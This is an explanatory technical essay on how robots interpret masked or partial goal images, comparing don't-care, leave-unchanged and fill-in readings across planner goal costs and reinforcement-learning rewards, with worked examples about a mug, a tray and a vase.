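# Masked and partial goal images: what a robot should do with the parts of the scene left unspecified

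## What does a goal image ask for, and what could a missing part mean?

A goal image shows how a scene should look when a robot has finished its task. The user photographs the desired result, or has an image generator draw it, and the robot acts until the view from its camera matches the image. The user doesn't have to program a reward or describe positions in words, and can set a new task by providing a new picture.

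But pictures also specify things the user doesn't care about. A photograph of a mug on a tray also records where the vase stood, how the light fell and where the robot had parked its arm. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96 simulated episodes in which a planner had to push a T-shaped block until the scene matched a goal image. The block ended up in the right place in 79 episodes, but the block and the pusher (the small disc that does the pushing) both ended up where the image showed them in only 62. The task's official success criterion requires both. With a second prediction model, the figures were 80 and 68. Someone who only wanted the block moved would count most of the extra failures under the official criterion as successes.

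One remedy is to mask or crop out the parts of the picture that don't matter. But the masked picture doesn't show what the robot should do with the hidden parts. Hiding a part could mean that any outcome is acceptable there, that the robot should leave that part of the scene as it is, or that the robot should arrange it in whatever way usually goes with the visible part.

### How a robot uses a goal

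One of two common ways to turn a goal into behaviour is a goal-conditioned policy, a learned controller that takes the current observation and a goal and outputs an action. Such a policy is hard to train by trial and error because at first it almost never reaches the goal, so it has almost no successes to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gets around this by taking a recorded trajectory that missed its goal, relabelling a state it did reach as the goal, and training on the result. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the world responds. On a toy problem of flipping bits to match a target pattern, a standard learner handled up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

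The same paper formally defines a goal as a test that a state passes or fails, and the test may concern only some properties of the state. For a point on a plane, for example, a goal can fix the x coordinate and leave y open. The paper's simulated robot tasks use state vectors (lists of positions, angles and speeds) instead of pictures, and the goal specifies only where a box or puck should end up, within a tolerance. The gripper's final position doesn't affect success. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, note that most benchmarks still use target states or observations as goals, while many different end states would do for a task like folding the laundry.

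The other way is to plan with a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will record after a given action, usually as a compressed numerical description rather than as pixels. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes the usual loop. A search procedure proposes many action sequences, and the world model predicts where each would lead. A goal cost measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal, and the planner tries to minimise it. The robot executes the first action of the selected sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

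In their system, an encoder cuts each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch by 1,280 numbers. The goal cost is the average squared difference between the predicted numbers and those of the goal image. All patches have equal weight, so a patch of vase counts for as much as a patch of mug. The planner ranks candidate plans by this cost alone, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states for planners of the same type.

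### Five ways to leave something out

A goal mask marks which parts of a goal are visible, meaning specified, and which are hidden. Engineers hide parts in different ways, and the method affects what the robot receives.

- Cropping cuts the picture down to the region of interest. Unless the system also stores where the crop came from, the position of that region in the scene is lost along with everything around it.
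- Blacking out keeps the picture at its full size and sets the hidden pixels to zero.
- A learned mask token does the job inside a transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of vectors, or tokens. A special vector stands in for each missing piece. *Masked Autoencoding for Scalable and Generalizable Decision Making* (2022) puts masked tokens between a start state and a goal, and the model fills in the actions that connect them. *UniMASK* (2022) treats a whole range of tasks, goal-reaching included, as different choices of which tokens to hide.
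- A separate mask channel accompanies the goal: a second array with a one for every entry the user has specified and a zero for every other.
- Zero weight in the goal cost leaves the picture intact and multiplies the error in the unwanted patches by zero. Weights can also take values in between. The goal cost that Jia and colleagues use multiplies the error in the robot's own position by 0.1.

It is also possible to hide the whole goal image, as the navigation policy *NoMaD* (2023) does when the robot should simply explore.

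Blacking out the unspecified region is the simplest of these, but a black vase or a deep shadow also produces pixel values at or near zero. A network that receives only the blacked-out picture therefore cannot distinguish "nothing specified here" from "something dark should be here". Suppose the region hides a white vase, and a planner compares the picture with its predictions pixel by pixel. An outcome in which a dark cloth covers the vase then scores better than one in which the vase stands untouched. Painting the region grey causes the same problem with grey objects.

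The same problem arises with state vectors, where a zero can mean something quite different. *InterPrior* (Xu, Schulter and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for a simulated humanoid that handles objects. It codes each goal as the difference between the desired state and the current one, with zeros in the entries that the user leaves open. On its own, a difference of zero means "stay exactly as you are now", so the controller also receives a binary mask, which lets it distinguish a real zero from a missing entry. The mask identifies the missing entries but doesn't specify what should happen to them.

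### Target masks do a different job

A target mask, which is easy to mistake for a goal mask, marks the object to reach in the robot's current camera view. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one. At every time step, the system locates the target in the latest frame from a camera near the robot's gripper and adds a binary channel to the frame, set to 1 inside a box around the target and 0 elsewhere. The policy receives the three most recent frames with their masks, together with the arm's joint positions and last action, and outputs joint velocities.

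In simulated reaching tests with two models of robot arm, success meant bringing the gripper within 10 centimetres of the object. The policies succeeded in 99.9% of trials on average, both for objects from training and for new ones. Policies that received the target's exact 3D position instead succeeded in 98.9% and 98.8%.

A target mask, however, shows where the mug is now, not where it should end up. The software redraws the mask whenever the mug or the camera moves. Shahriar and colleagues say that the mask alone gives the robot a skill for reaching but not for manipulation in general. When they trained an arm to lift objects 30 centimetres above a table, they included the height in the reward, and the mask went blank as soon as both fingers touched the object.

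The dark area of a target mask therefore means "not the target". It describes the current scene and doesn't tell the robot what to do with the vase. An empty mask also means different things for targets and goals. *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (2026) reports 96% success with the correct target mask and 2% with an empty one, presumably because the policy had nothing to aim at. An empty goal mask, on one reading, would give the robot a goal that every possible scene satisfies.

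Target masks remain in use because they work well with new objects. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (Wang, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, a simulated arm grasped about 90% of both familiar and unfamiliar objects when it had an accurate mask. With a generic picture of the object, it grasped 62% of familiar objects and 28% of unfamiliar ones. Such a picture shows what an apple looks like, not how the table should look afterwards, so it isn't a goal image either. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) gives a two-armed robot a new target mask for each subtask and uses a written instruction to specify what to do with the object.

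### A mug, a tray and a vase

Suppose a table starts with three things on it: a mug at the left edge, a tray in the middle and a vase just behind the tray. The user wants the mug on the tray. The goal image shows it there, and the user hides everything in the image except the mug.

Let s₀ be the start state, s the end state, g the goal, and m the goal mask, which has a 1 for each visible entry and a 0 for each hidden one. The state s is easiest to think of as a list of object positions. The entry-by-entry product m·s is the visible part of the end state, and (1 − m)·s is the hidden part.

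On the don't-care reading, the end state has to match the goal wherever the goal is visible:

m·s = m·g

There is no further condition, so the vase may end up behind the tray, at the far corner, or in any other position the state can represent.

The leave-unchanged reading keeps that condition and adds a second:

(1 − m)·s = (1 − m)·s₀

Hidden things should end up as they were at the start. The start state is here the baseline for measuring change, so a hidden vase that has moved counts as a side effect, a change that is not part of the goal.

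The fill-in reading has no second equation. It takes the end states that satisfy the first one and ranks them by

p( (1 − m)·s | m·g, s₀ )

which is the probability, judged by the training data, of the hidden part given the visible part and the start. Suppose that in the recordings people who put a mug on this tray had nearly always pushed the vase to the far corner first, to make room. Then the top-ranked outcome has the vase in the corner. If they had nearly always left it alone, the top-ranked outcome would be the one that the leave-unchanged reading demands. The data decide, and the user may never have seen the data.

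This last reading describes some humanoid controllers well. Xu and colleagues want the parts of a motion that the user leaves open to stay "diverse and natural". The controller in *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026) receives a partly specified movement with a mask and fills in the rest of the body's motion as it learned to in pretraining. Both cases describe bodies with state vectors, so neither is direct evidence about vases in camera images.

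A count shows how far apart the readings are. Let each of the three objects stand in any of ten positions, independently of the others, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible end states. The visible mug fixes one position. Under don't care the tray and the vase remain free, so 10 × 10 = 100 end states satisfy the goal. Under leave unchanged exactly one does. Fill-in starts from the same 100 and puts them in order. Every further hidden object with ten positions multiplies the don't-care count by ten and leaves the other count at one. (A robot rarely chooses among end states at random, and an object that nobody touches tends to stay put, so the chance of an undisturbed table is usually better than one in a hundred.)

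In ninety of the hundred end states, the mug is where the picture shows it but the tray is no longer under it, so the user does not get what they wanted, a mug on a tray. Under the don't-care reading, ruling these out requires making the tray visible too, which leaves ten end states, one for each position of the vase.

Interpreting a missing part as "leave unchanged" can have the opposite problem and allow too few end states. If the vase had started in the spot on the tray where the mug has to go, the robot could not put the mug there and also leave the vase where it was.

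### When a full goal image amounts to "leave unchanged"

A goal image with nothing hidden requires s = g in every entry. Meeting this requirement leaves the rest of the table unchanged only if the rest of the image shows the table as it was at the start, that is, if (1 − m)·g = (1 − m)·s₀.

That holds when someone makes the goal image by changing only the mug in the robot's current view. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, train image generators to do roughly this. Their system marks the regions where the objects to be moved start and end up, then draws the goal. During training, they apply the leave-unchanged condition as a penalty that grows with every difference from the starting picture outside the marked regions. *UMPNet* (2021) also compares the start with the goal, but does so to decide which part of an object to move, such as one door of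 a double-door fridge. It computes where the two observations differ, and the full goal image requires no change where they agree.

The marked regions in Chatterjee and colleagues' system also deal with a problem specific to pixels. If the mask showed only the mug's new place, the hidden part would include its old place, and leaving those pixels unchanged would require a mug to still be there. Chatterjee and colleagues exempt both places from the requirement to stay unchanged. A list of object positions doesn't have this problem, because the mug has only one entry.

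In other cases, matching the full goal image and leaving unspecified parts unchanged require different actions. If someone has moved a vase since yesterday's photograph, matching the full image means carrying it back, while the leave-unchanged reading means leaving it where it is now. Generated images can also add unrequested changes to the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues found that strong general-purpose image editors make changes that the instruction never mentioned and sometimes invent objects, and these become part of the target for a policy that receives the whole image. The robot's own position can also be unintentionally specified. In the block-pushing task, the goal image shows the pusher where a demonstration happened to leave it. Matching the full image means parking the pusher there, and leaving it unchanged would mean driving it back to its starting point, though a user who only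 wanted the block moved has no reason to prefer either.

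## How do planners that compare predicted images with a goal treat the regions left out?

A planner that compares predicted images with a goal can learn to predict the effects of its actions before it is given a goal. It later uses the goal to score its predictions, so what happens to a vase masked out of the goal image depends on the scoring rule. Policies trained on masked goals have no separate rule to inspect, but a planner's rule is usually a short formula that shows whether toppling the vase worsens the score.

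### From a goal cost to a movement

Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, trained a video prediction model on 50,000 pushing attempts. Ten robot arms made random pushes in bins of 10 to 20 objects, and the recordings contained no goals or rewards. The goal came later, when a user asked the robot to push a particular object to a particular place.

As described earlier, the robot acts on such a request by predicting and scoring many action sequences, executing the first action of the best one, and planning again. The planner usually searches for sequences with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch at random, keeps the few sequences with the lowest cost, draws a new batch close to them, and repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017) used three rounds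 of 200 sequences and kept the best ten each time.

The planner ranks candidates by cost alone, so two plans that differ only in a region with zero weight tie, and the robot follows one of them by chance. A plan that is even slightly better in the visible part ranks higher, however much damage it does in the hidden part. Zero weight therefore produces the don't-care reading, whether or not the engineer intended it. The cost gives the robot no reason to seek out the vase, but the robot will knock it over if the best plan for the mug happens to pass through it.

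### Scoring the whole image

Without any mask, the usual goal cost is the average squared difference described earlier, also called the mean squared error. Mylonas and Spyropoulos write it as

c(z, z_g) = (1 / ND) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (z_ij − z_g,ij)²

where z describes the predicted final image, z_g describes the goal image, i runs over the N = 256 patches, and j runs over the D = 1,280 numbers for each patch.

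If the user made the goal image by editing the current view, any disturbance of the vase makes the predicted image match the goal less closely. The rule then comes close to the leave-unchanged reading, but it penalizes disturbing the vase rather than forbidding it. The penalty depends on how many patches the vase covers and how much their descriptions change, not on what the vase is worth. A plan that knocks over a small, distant vase can still rank first if it brings a larger part of the picture closer to the goal.

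The robot itself often takes up more of the image than the objects it has to move. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, warn that the arm and shadows dominate the cost when a planner compares images pixel by pixel. In a common failure, the planner moved the arm to its position in the goal image and disregarded the smaller objects. Groth, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Goal-Conditioned End-to-End Visuomotor Control for Versatile Skill Primitives*, describe the same problem in simulated experiments that compared Visual Foresight with their own controllers. They gave Visual Foresight ten intermediate goal images from a successful demonstration instead of only the final one, but it still pushed the right cube onto the right target in only 7% of 100 trials, compared with 79% to 89% for their controllers. It also failed every time at picking up a cube and placing it. The goal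 cost may not be the only cause, since Groth and colleagues attribute the planner's loose grasps to the random sampling of actions.

The size of the arm in the image can also affect whether the planner chooses a plan that topples the vase. Suppose one plan topples the vase, which makes 8 patches differ from the goal image, but leaves the arm exactly where the goal image shows it. Another plan leaves the vase standing but the arm in a different place, which makes 20 patches differ. If each differing patch adds the same error, the first plan has the lower total error and ranks higher. Masking out the arm would reverse the ranking, so leaving one part of a goal image unspecified can help the planner preserve another part of the scene.

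The whole-image cost can also be a poor measure of progress when no arm is in the picture. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had a planner steer a ball through a simulated pair of rooms to the position shown in a goal image. When the ball started in the other room, it reached the goal in only 6 of 25 cases, because heading for the doorway could at first make the picture look less like the goal. They then added a small network on top of the image descriptions, trained mainly to make the cost lower at later moments of successful runs than at earlier ones. This raised the number of successes to 24 of 25. Across all starting positions, success rose from 54% to 98%, and in a second maze from 82% to 96%. Only the ball could move in these environments, so the results don't show whether the adjusted cost would still reflect changes elsewhere in a scene, such as a toppled vase.

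### Scoring a few chosen pixels

An older approach doesn't compare whole pictures at all. In Finn and Levine's system, the user clicks on a pixel of the mug, say, and then on the place where that pixel should end up. The prediction model estimates how the pixels in the picture will move, so it can follow the chosen one, called a designated pixel, through an imagined push. Finn and Levine ranked plans by the probability that the pixel would arrive. When the goal is far away, however, that probability is close to zero for nearly every plan and gives the search little to go on. In 2017, Ebert and colleagues therefore switched to the expected distance, added up over the predicted time steps:

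c = Σₜ E[ ‖d_t − d_g‖ ]

Here d_t is the predicted position of the pixel at time t, and d_g is the position the user wants. The planner adds the costs of all designated pixels if there are several.

All the other pixels are left out of the score. Ebert and colleagues count this as a strength in their 2018 paper, because clutter no longer affects the result. If the user also provides a goal image, the 2018 system uses it to locate the marked objects more accurately, but still checks the match only at the marked points. The rest of the goal image, including the vase, doesn't affect the score.

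The user can still protect an object by marking one of its pixels and giving that pixel the same start and goal position. This applies the leave-unchanged reading to a single point. Ebert and colleagues tested it with a real Sawyer robot arm and camera images. The user marked a pixel on each of two objects, and the robot had to push one to the far side of the other without moving the other. The test covered eight combinations of objects and goals, using two objects from the training data and two new ones.

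The purpose of the experiment was to compare two prediction models. The gripper could block the camera's view of the obstacle during a push, and the older model then tended to predict that the obstacle had moved off with the arm. The newer model could copy the obstacle's appearance back from the first image. A person marked the final positions of the objects. The 2018 paper gives these averages, in pixels of a 64 × 64 image, with standard errors:

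| Prediction model | Target's progress towards its goal | Obstacle (negative means displaced) |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.83 ± 0.25 | −1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Newer | 10.6 ± 0.82 | −1.5 ± 0.2 |

The 2017 paper labels the same averages as results for new objects only. For familiar objects, it reports that the newer model moved the target 8.2 pixels closer and displaced the obstacle by 0.9 pixels.

A displacement of 1.5 pixels is a little over 2% of the image's width. If the scale of the paper's other pushing tests applies here (15 pixels to about 7.5 centimetres), the obstacle moved less than a centimetre. The older model moved the new obstacles slightly less, but it also barely moved the target.

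This kind of protection is also only a penalty, which progress elsewhere can outweigh. In the 2017 version both pixels have equal weight, so a plan that brings the target ten pixels closer and moves the obstacle by 1.5 pixels ranks above a plan that does neither. A single pixel also doesn't fix an object's orientation, so an obstacle could turn around its marked point without penalty.

It is unclear how much marking the obstacle helped, because it was marked in every trial. The closest thing to a comparison is in the appendix of the 2017 paper, where Ebert and colleagues write that the planner usually finds a way around a marked obstacle but can't yet work out that it has to push an object around an unmarked one. They attribute this to the prediction model, which is very uncertain about what happens when the arm pushes one object into another. Better predictions would let the planner avoid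 an unmarked obstacle that would spoil the push, but the cost function would still not penalize it for shoving aside one that moves easily.

### Scoring only where the two images differ

Clicking on every object worth protecting takes effort, and Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DDP-WM*, use a mask that needs no clicks. Their system compares the current camera image with the goal image pixel by pixel. It sets a binary mask M to 1 where the two differ and to 0 everywhere else, and scores the final predicted state only inside the mask:

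c = MSE( ẑ_T ⊙ M, z_goal ⊙ M )

Here ẑ_T is the predicted description of the final image, MSE is the mean squared error from before, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Yin and colleagues introduced the mask because they found that comparing every patch adds noise. Most of the picture is usually static background. Small prediction errors there vary from one candidate plan to the next, and over many patches they can distort the ranking of the plans.

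But the mask also changes the goal. In the mug example, an edited goal image shows the vase where it now stands, so under a full comparison the robot must leave it there to match the goal. The difference mask removes this requirement because the current and goal images agree there. The planner therefore treats the vase as a don't-care region, even though the user hid nothing in the goal image.

DDP-WM also contains another mask, separate from the one in the goal cost. A small network predicts which patches an action will change, and the model concentrates its computation on those. They could well include a vase in the path of the arm. The planner would then have a detailed prediction of the vase falling, but it would not affect the goal cost because the goal mask gives those patches zero weight.

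Yin and colleagues tested the cost mask on simulated images from Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block from the previous section. They also switched off a correction module, which adjusts the predicted descriptions of background patches because these shift slightly when an object elsewhere moves. The success rates were:

| | With cost mask | Without cost mask |
|---|---|---|
| With correction module | 98% | 90% |
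| Without correction module | 70% | 62% |

The cost mask adds eight percentage points to the success rate in both rows. Without it, the full model succeeds 90% of the time, the same as DINO-WM, an earlier model that treats all patches alike. In their ICML 2026 slides, Yin and colleagues attribute the gain over DINO-WM to better predictions, but on Push-T the higher success rate also depended on the mask.

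These figures are good evidence that background noise hampers planning, but they are not evidence about side effects, because only the block and the pusher can move in Push-T. The goal covers the block's position, so an episode in which the planner knocks the block out of place counts as a failure rather than a success with a side effect. By the earlier count of end states, the don't-care and leave-unchanged readings allow the same single outcome when a scene has no hidden objects. A planner could therefore score 98% on Push-T whether it would knock other objects off a table or steer around them.

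Another of Yin and colleagues' tasks would have made a better test. In this task, a simulated robot pushes about a hundred loose particles into a desired shape. Particles already in the right place look the same in both images, so they fall outside the mask, and a careless push can scatter them. The score is the distance between the final and desired arrangements, so scattering these particles would make it worse. DDP-WM did slightly better than DINO-WM (0.24 against 0.26, where lower is better), but Yin and colleagues report no run of this task with the mask switched off, so the mask's own effect is unknown.

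### Two plans for the mug

Suppose the planner must choose between two plans for the table with the mug, the tray and the vase. The goal image is an edited copy of the current view. Plan A puts the mug exactly where the goal image shows it, but the arm topples the vase on the way, so 8 of the 256 patches don't match the goal image. Plan B leaves the vase alone but puts the mug slightly out of place, so 2 patches don't match.

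Suppose a spoiled patch has an error of 1 and every other patch has an error of 0. The current image and the goal image differ only in the mug's old and new places. The vase lands outside those regions, and plan B's two spoiled patches lie inside them. For the designated pixels, suppose that the mug's pixel ends up 3 pixels from its goal under plan B, that the vase's pixel moves 12 pixels under plan A, and that only final positions count.

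| Scoring rule | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Robot follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 8/256 ≈ 0.031 | 2/256 ≈ 0.008 | B |
| One pixel on the mug | 0 | 3 | A |
| One pixel each on the mug and the vase | 12 | 3 | B |
| Difference mask | 0 | 2/256 ≈ 0.008 | A |

Plan A's cost in the last row would still be zero even if it smashed a whole shelf of vases outside the mask. Under the whole-image rule, the robot avoids toppling the vase only because the fall changes enough patches. If the vase stood further from the camera and its fall changed only one patch, plan A's cost would be 1/256, and the robot would topple the vase under that rule too.

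Most users would probably accept a mug slightly off target to save a vase, but they might not accept one hanging over the edge of the tray to save a plastic pot. Patch counts and pixel distances don't measure how much each error matters to the user.

### When the fallen vase starts to count

After plan A has knocked over the vase, the next camera image shows it fallen, while the goal image shows it upright. If the system compares the images again, the difference mask will now include the vase, and the planner will start to score it.

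Yin and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they recompute the mask. They define it as the difference between the goal and the "current observation image", and the planning algorithm that uses it runs at every decision step, so the more natural interpretation is that they do.

If the system recomputes the mask during the task, the vase counts only after it has been moved or knocked over. If the robot has pushed the vase aside, the planner can find a way to push it back. If the vase is broken, or the arm can't stand it up, it adds about the same cost to every plan and hardly changes their ranking. If the system computes the mask only once, at the start, the fallen vase never enters the cost. In both versions, the planner doesn't count the damage while the robot can still avoid it.

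Recomputing the mask also removes protection from work the robot has already finished. Once the mug is on the tray, that part of the image matches the goal and drops out of the mask. If the planner then has to push the vase back into place, the cost function no longer penalizes disturbing the mug. If the arm knocks the mug out of place, the mug returns to the mask, and the vase drops out once it is back in position. On a crowded table, a robot could in principle keep undoing its own work. Push-T has a mild version of this problem, since the block can be in place while the pusher still has to reach its parking spot. The 98% success rate suggests that the problem seldom caused lasting trouble there.

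A designated pixel on the vase works differently, because its goal position stays where the user set it at the start. The planner penalizes any plan that the model expects to move the vase, before the robot has done anything. If the vase does move, the penalty remains until it is back in place. This depends on the system tracking the pixel correctly. In their 2017 experiments, Ebert and colleagues found that the system lost track of the pixel when something repeatedly blocked the camera's view of it.

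## How does a reward decide what a masked part of the goal means?

Unlike a planner's goal cost, the reward in reinforcement learning is used only during training. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that earn more reward, and afterwards the robot runs the trained policy without the reward. Whether the robot avoids damaging a masked vase therefore depends on the success test used in training, which its user may never have seen.

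Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, each train a policy to put the mug on the tray. Both policies take the current state, the goal and the goal mask as inputs. Anna's success test is the don't-care condition, m·s = m·g. Ben's test adds the leave-unchanged condition, (1 − m)·s = (1 − m)·s₀.

A common reward, which the benchmark *OGBench* (2024) uses, is −1 for every step until the test passes. Say the robot can deliver the mug in 20 steps by sweeping the vase aside, or in 25 by going round it. Under Anna's test, the rewards add up to −20 for sweeping and −25 for the detour, so training favours sweeping. Under Ben's test, sweeping doesn't count as success unless the robot also puts the vase back, so training favours the detour. This holds whether the mask reaches the network as zeros, a learned token or a separate channel, as long as the network can tell which entries are hidden.

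Anna's test makes every final position of the vase equally good. The vase can still matter during the task, because the robot needs more steps if the vase blocks its path. The test also doesn't determine which of the equally good outcomes the robot will produce. That depends partly on chance and on the recordings the policy learned from.

### Filling the hidden entries with the present

An early use of goal masks was to make training easier. Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018), in *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated arm to push a block to a point on a table or lift it to a point above it, with goals given as coordinates rather than images. Early in training, the arm almost never lifts the block to the right point, but if the mask hides the height, moving the block to the right place on the table counts as reaching the goal.

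Their formula for a masked goal is

g_t^m = g ⊙ m + o_t ⊙ (1 − m)

where o_t is the observation at step t. Visible entries keep the values the user asked for, and hidden entries take whatever values they have at that moment. The success test passes when the distance between observation and goal is below a small threshold. A hidden entry adds o_t − o_t = 0 to that distance, so it always passes. This is Anna's test in another form.

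The important part is the subscript t. If the system filled the hidden entries only once, with the starting observation o₀, and still scored the whole vector, a hidden entry would add o_t − o₀ to the distance. The robot would then have to leave it as it was, within the threshold, which is Ben's test. Here are both versions for a mug that has to travel from 10 to 50 centimetres along a line and shoves a vase ahead of it:

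| Moment | Mug and vase | Goal, refilled at every step | Goal, filled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 40 | 50, 40 | 50, 40 |
| Halfway | 35, 45 | 50, 45 | 50, 40 |
| End | 50, 60 | 50, 60 | 50, 40 |

The two goals are identical at the start, so nobody could tell from the policy's first input whether the vase is free or protected. By the end, the vase is at 60. The refilled goal also places it there, so the robot has succeeded under that goal, but the goal filled once still places it 20 centimetres away.

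Eppe and colleagues describe a policy that receives the observation and the goal but no separate mask. For such a policy, "50, 40" could also be a complete goal in which the vase should stay where it is. With refilling, a hidden entry looks the same at every step as an entry that is already correct, so the policy has to act the same way in both cases.

In preliminary experiments, Eppe and colleagues instead set the hidden goal entries and the matching observation entries to zero, which worked worse. They give no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that zeroing the observation also removes information the arm needs, such as how high the block is.

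The rest of the method chooses which entries to hide. It estimates the chance of reaching a masked goal by multiplying the success rates of the visible coordinates. If the arm gets each of the two table coordinates right 50% of the time and the height right 10% of the time, the estimate is 2.5% for the complete goal and 25% with the height hidden. The best target for this estimate ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on the task and the learner.

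Lifting benefited most from masks. Without them, the basic learner never reached the goal in 300 rounds of training, and adding hindsight relabelling didn't help the median run. With masks, the median run learned the task in about 170 rounds, or about 20 with relabelling. In the pushing task, masks cut the basic learner's training from about 110 rounds to 70, but slightly slowed the learner that used relabelling. These results show that partial goals are useful practice for complete ones, but not how a robot treats a hidden object, because the goals covered only the block.

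### Giving every entry its own weight

A mask has only two settings per entry. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, replace the goal with a probability distribution over states and reward the policy for reaching likely ones. In the simplest case the distribution is a Gaussian, and the reward at each step is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The vector μ holds the desired values, and Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, holds the precisions, which work as weights. If the matrix has entries only on its diagonal, the reward simplifies to

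r(s) = −½ · Σᵢ λᵢ (sᵢ − μᵢ)²

where λᵢ is the precision of entry i. A precision of zero removes the entry from the reward, which gives the don't-care reading. A high precision around the starting value gives the leave-unchanged reading, though as a penalty and not as a strict condition.

Take the two plans from the previous section, now with distances in centimetres. Plan A puts the mug exactly on target and moves the vase by 12. Plan B leaves the vase alone and puts the mug 3 off target. The mug's precision is 1, and μ holds the vase's starting position. Counting only the final state, plan B always earns −½ · 9 = −4.5, and plan A earns −½ · λ · 144 = −72λ, where λ is the precision of the vase:

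| Precision of the vase | Reward of plan A | Reward of plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.5 | A |
| 0.0625 | −4.5 | −4.5 | tie |
| 1 | −72 | −4.5 | B |

The robot sees the same scene in both rows, with the vase in the same place, but moving the vase carries no penalty in the top row and a large one in the bottom row. In training, the reward also accrues at every step, so a robot that knocks the vase aside early and puts it back later still loses reward for the time in between.

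Off-diagonal entries can express goals that no mask can. In the earlier example, masking everything except the mug allowed end states in which the tray was no longer under the mug, and making the tray visible fixed it to one spot. With a precision of 1 for both the mug and the tray, an off-diagonal entry of −1 and equal desired positions, the reward becomes −½ (mug − tray)². This reward is highest when the mug is at the tray, wherever the tray is. One task on Nasiriany and colleagues' project page has this form. A robot has to put a red block into a sliding tray, wherever the tray and the other blocks are.

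Users can provide 30 to 50 example states in which the task is done instead of setting these numbers by hand, and the system fits the Gaussian that makes those examples most likely. If the vase stands somewhere different in every example, its position has a large variance and therefore a small precision. The system then sets every entry of the precision matrix between −0.25 and 0.25 to zero, so entries that would hardly affect the reward don't affect it at all.

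That cut-off depends on the units. Suppose the vase's position varies across the examples with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and isn't correlated with anything else. If the state vector uses centimetres, the position's precision is 1/10² = 0.01, and the system discards it. If the state vector uses metres, the precision is 1/0.1² = 100, and the system keeps it.

The examples can also specify something by accident. If nobody moved the vase while collecting them, the fitted Gaussian has very high precision around the vase's position. A robot that later finds the vase elsewhere earns more reward by moving it back, just as it would with an old goal photograph.

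Nasiriany and colleagues extended hindsight relabelling to train one policy for many such goals. They replace μ with a state the robot reached later in a recording and pair it with a covariance matrix drawn at random from those used before. The policy therefore practises reaching the same state under different criteria for what matters about it.

All the experiments ran in simulation. In one, a robot arm had to move a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks, with goals given as state vectors. In another, the policy saw only 48 × 48 pixel images and had to move the arm's hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions. A network compressed each image into a few numbers, and the system fitted the Gaussian to those numbers because setting a precision for every pixel by hand would be impractical. But the numbers needn't correspond to objects, so there may be no single number whose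 precision a user could set to zero to leave the vase's position unspecified.

The policies often did as well as policies trained on the true reward. They also beat an earlier method that trains a classifier on the examples and uses its output as the reward, although that method was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples. In a harder version, the arm had to place all four blocks one at a time, and the system identified which block mattered at each step. It completed many more of these steps than a policy that aimed directly for the complete final state, but it also had examples of each finished step, which the other policy lacked. Nasiriany and colleagues don't report how far the arm moved the blocks it was supposed to ignore.

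### Choosing the mask after training

Both methods so far deliberately leave entries out of the reward. In many benchmarks, however, the goal specifies more than the success test checks. *OGBench* gives the policy a complete state as its goal but counts an episode as a success if the objects are in the right places, regardless of the arm's pose or a cube's orientation. A policy trained by ordinary hindsight relabelling on complete states therefore practises a much stricter task than the one it is tested on.

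Researchers often deal with this by trimming the goal by hand before training. The relabelling method of Andrychowicz and colleagues already allowed for this, because it only needs a rule that turns a reached state into a goal that the state satisfies, and the rule can drop entries. In one maze task, *Transitive RL* (2025) cuts a humanoid's goal from 69 numbers to its two floor coordinates. But trimming permanently fixes which parts of the goal are ignored, so a policy trained only on cube positions can't later take a request about the cube's orientation.

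Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, make the choice of entries an input to the policy. They call the goal mask a query, written q, and require at least one entry to count. A complete state g and a query q together define a goal set:

G(g, q) = { s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g }

These are all the states that match g in the entries that count, which is the don't-care reading from the mug example. Measured positions almost never match exactly, so the success test uses an average squared difference with a tolerance ε:

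d_q(s′, g) = (1 / ‖q‖₀) · Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)²

c(s′) = 1 if d_q(s′, g) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here ‖q‖₀ is the number of entries that count. Dividing by this number can weaken each requirement as more entries are specified. With the same tolerance, if 28 entries count and only one is wrong, that entry can be about five times further off than if it were the only one that counted.

The method rests on the observation that a recording which reaches a state also reaches every goal set containing that state. A state with 28 entries has about 268 million possible queries, so a single reached state can serve as a successful example for any of them. Training on a fixed set of recordings goes as follows:

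1. Pick a recorded step: a state, the action taken and the next state.
2. Pick a complete state as the reference g. For estimating how good states and actions are, it is the current state 20% of the time, a later state from the same recording 50% of the time and a random state from the whole dataset otherwise. For training the policy itself, it is always a later state from the same recording.
3. Pick a query at random. In the standard version, 15% of queries count every entry and 15% count a random scattering of entries. The rest count one to four unbroken stretches of the state vector, each covering 15% to 40% of it.
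4. Replace the entries that don't count with filler values, in the goal and in a copy of the current state, and give both to the network along with q.
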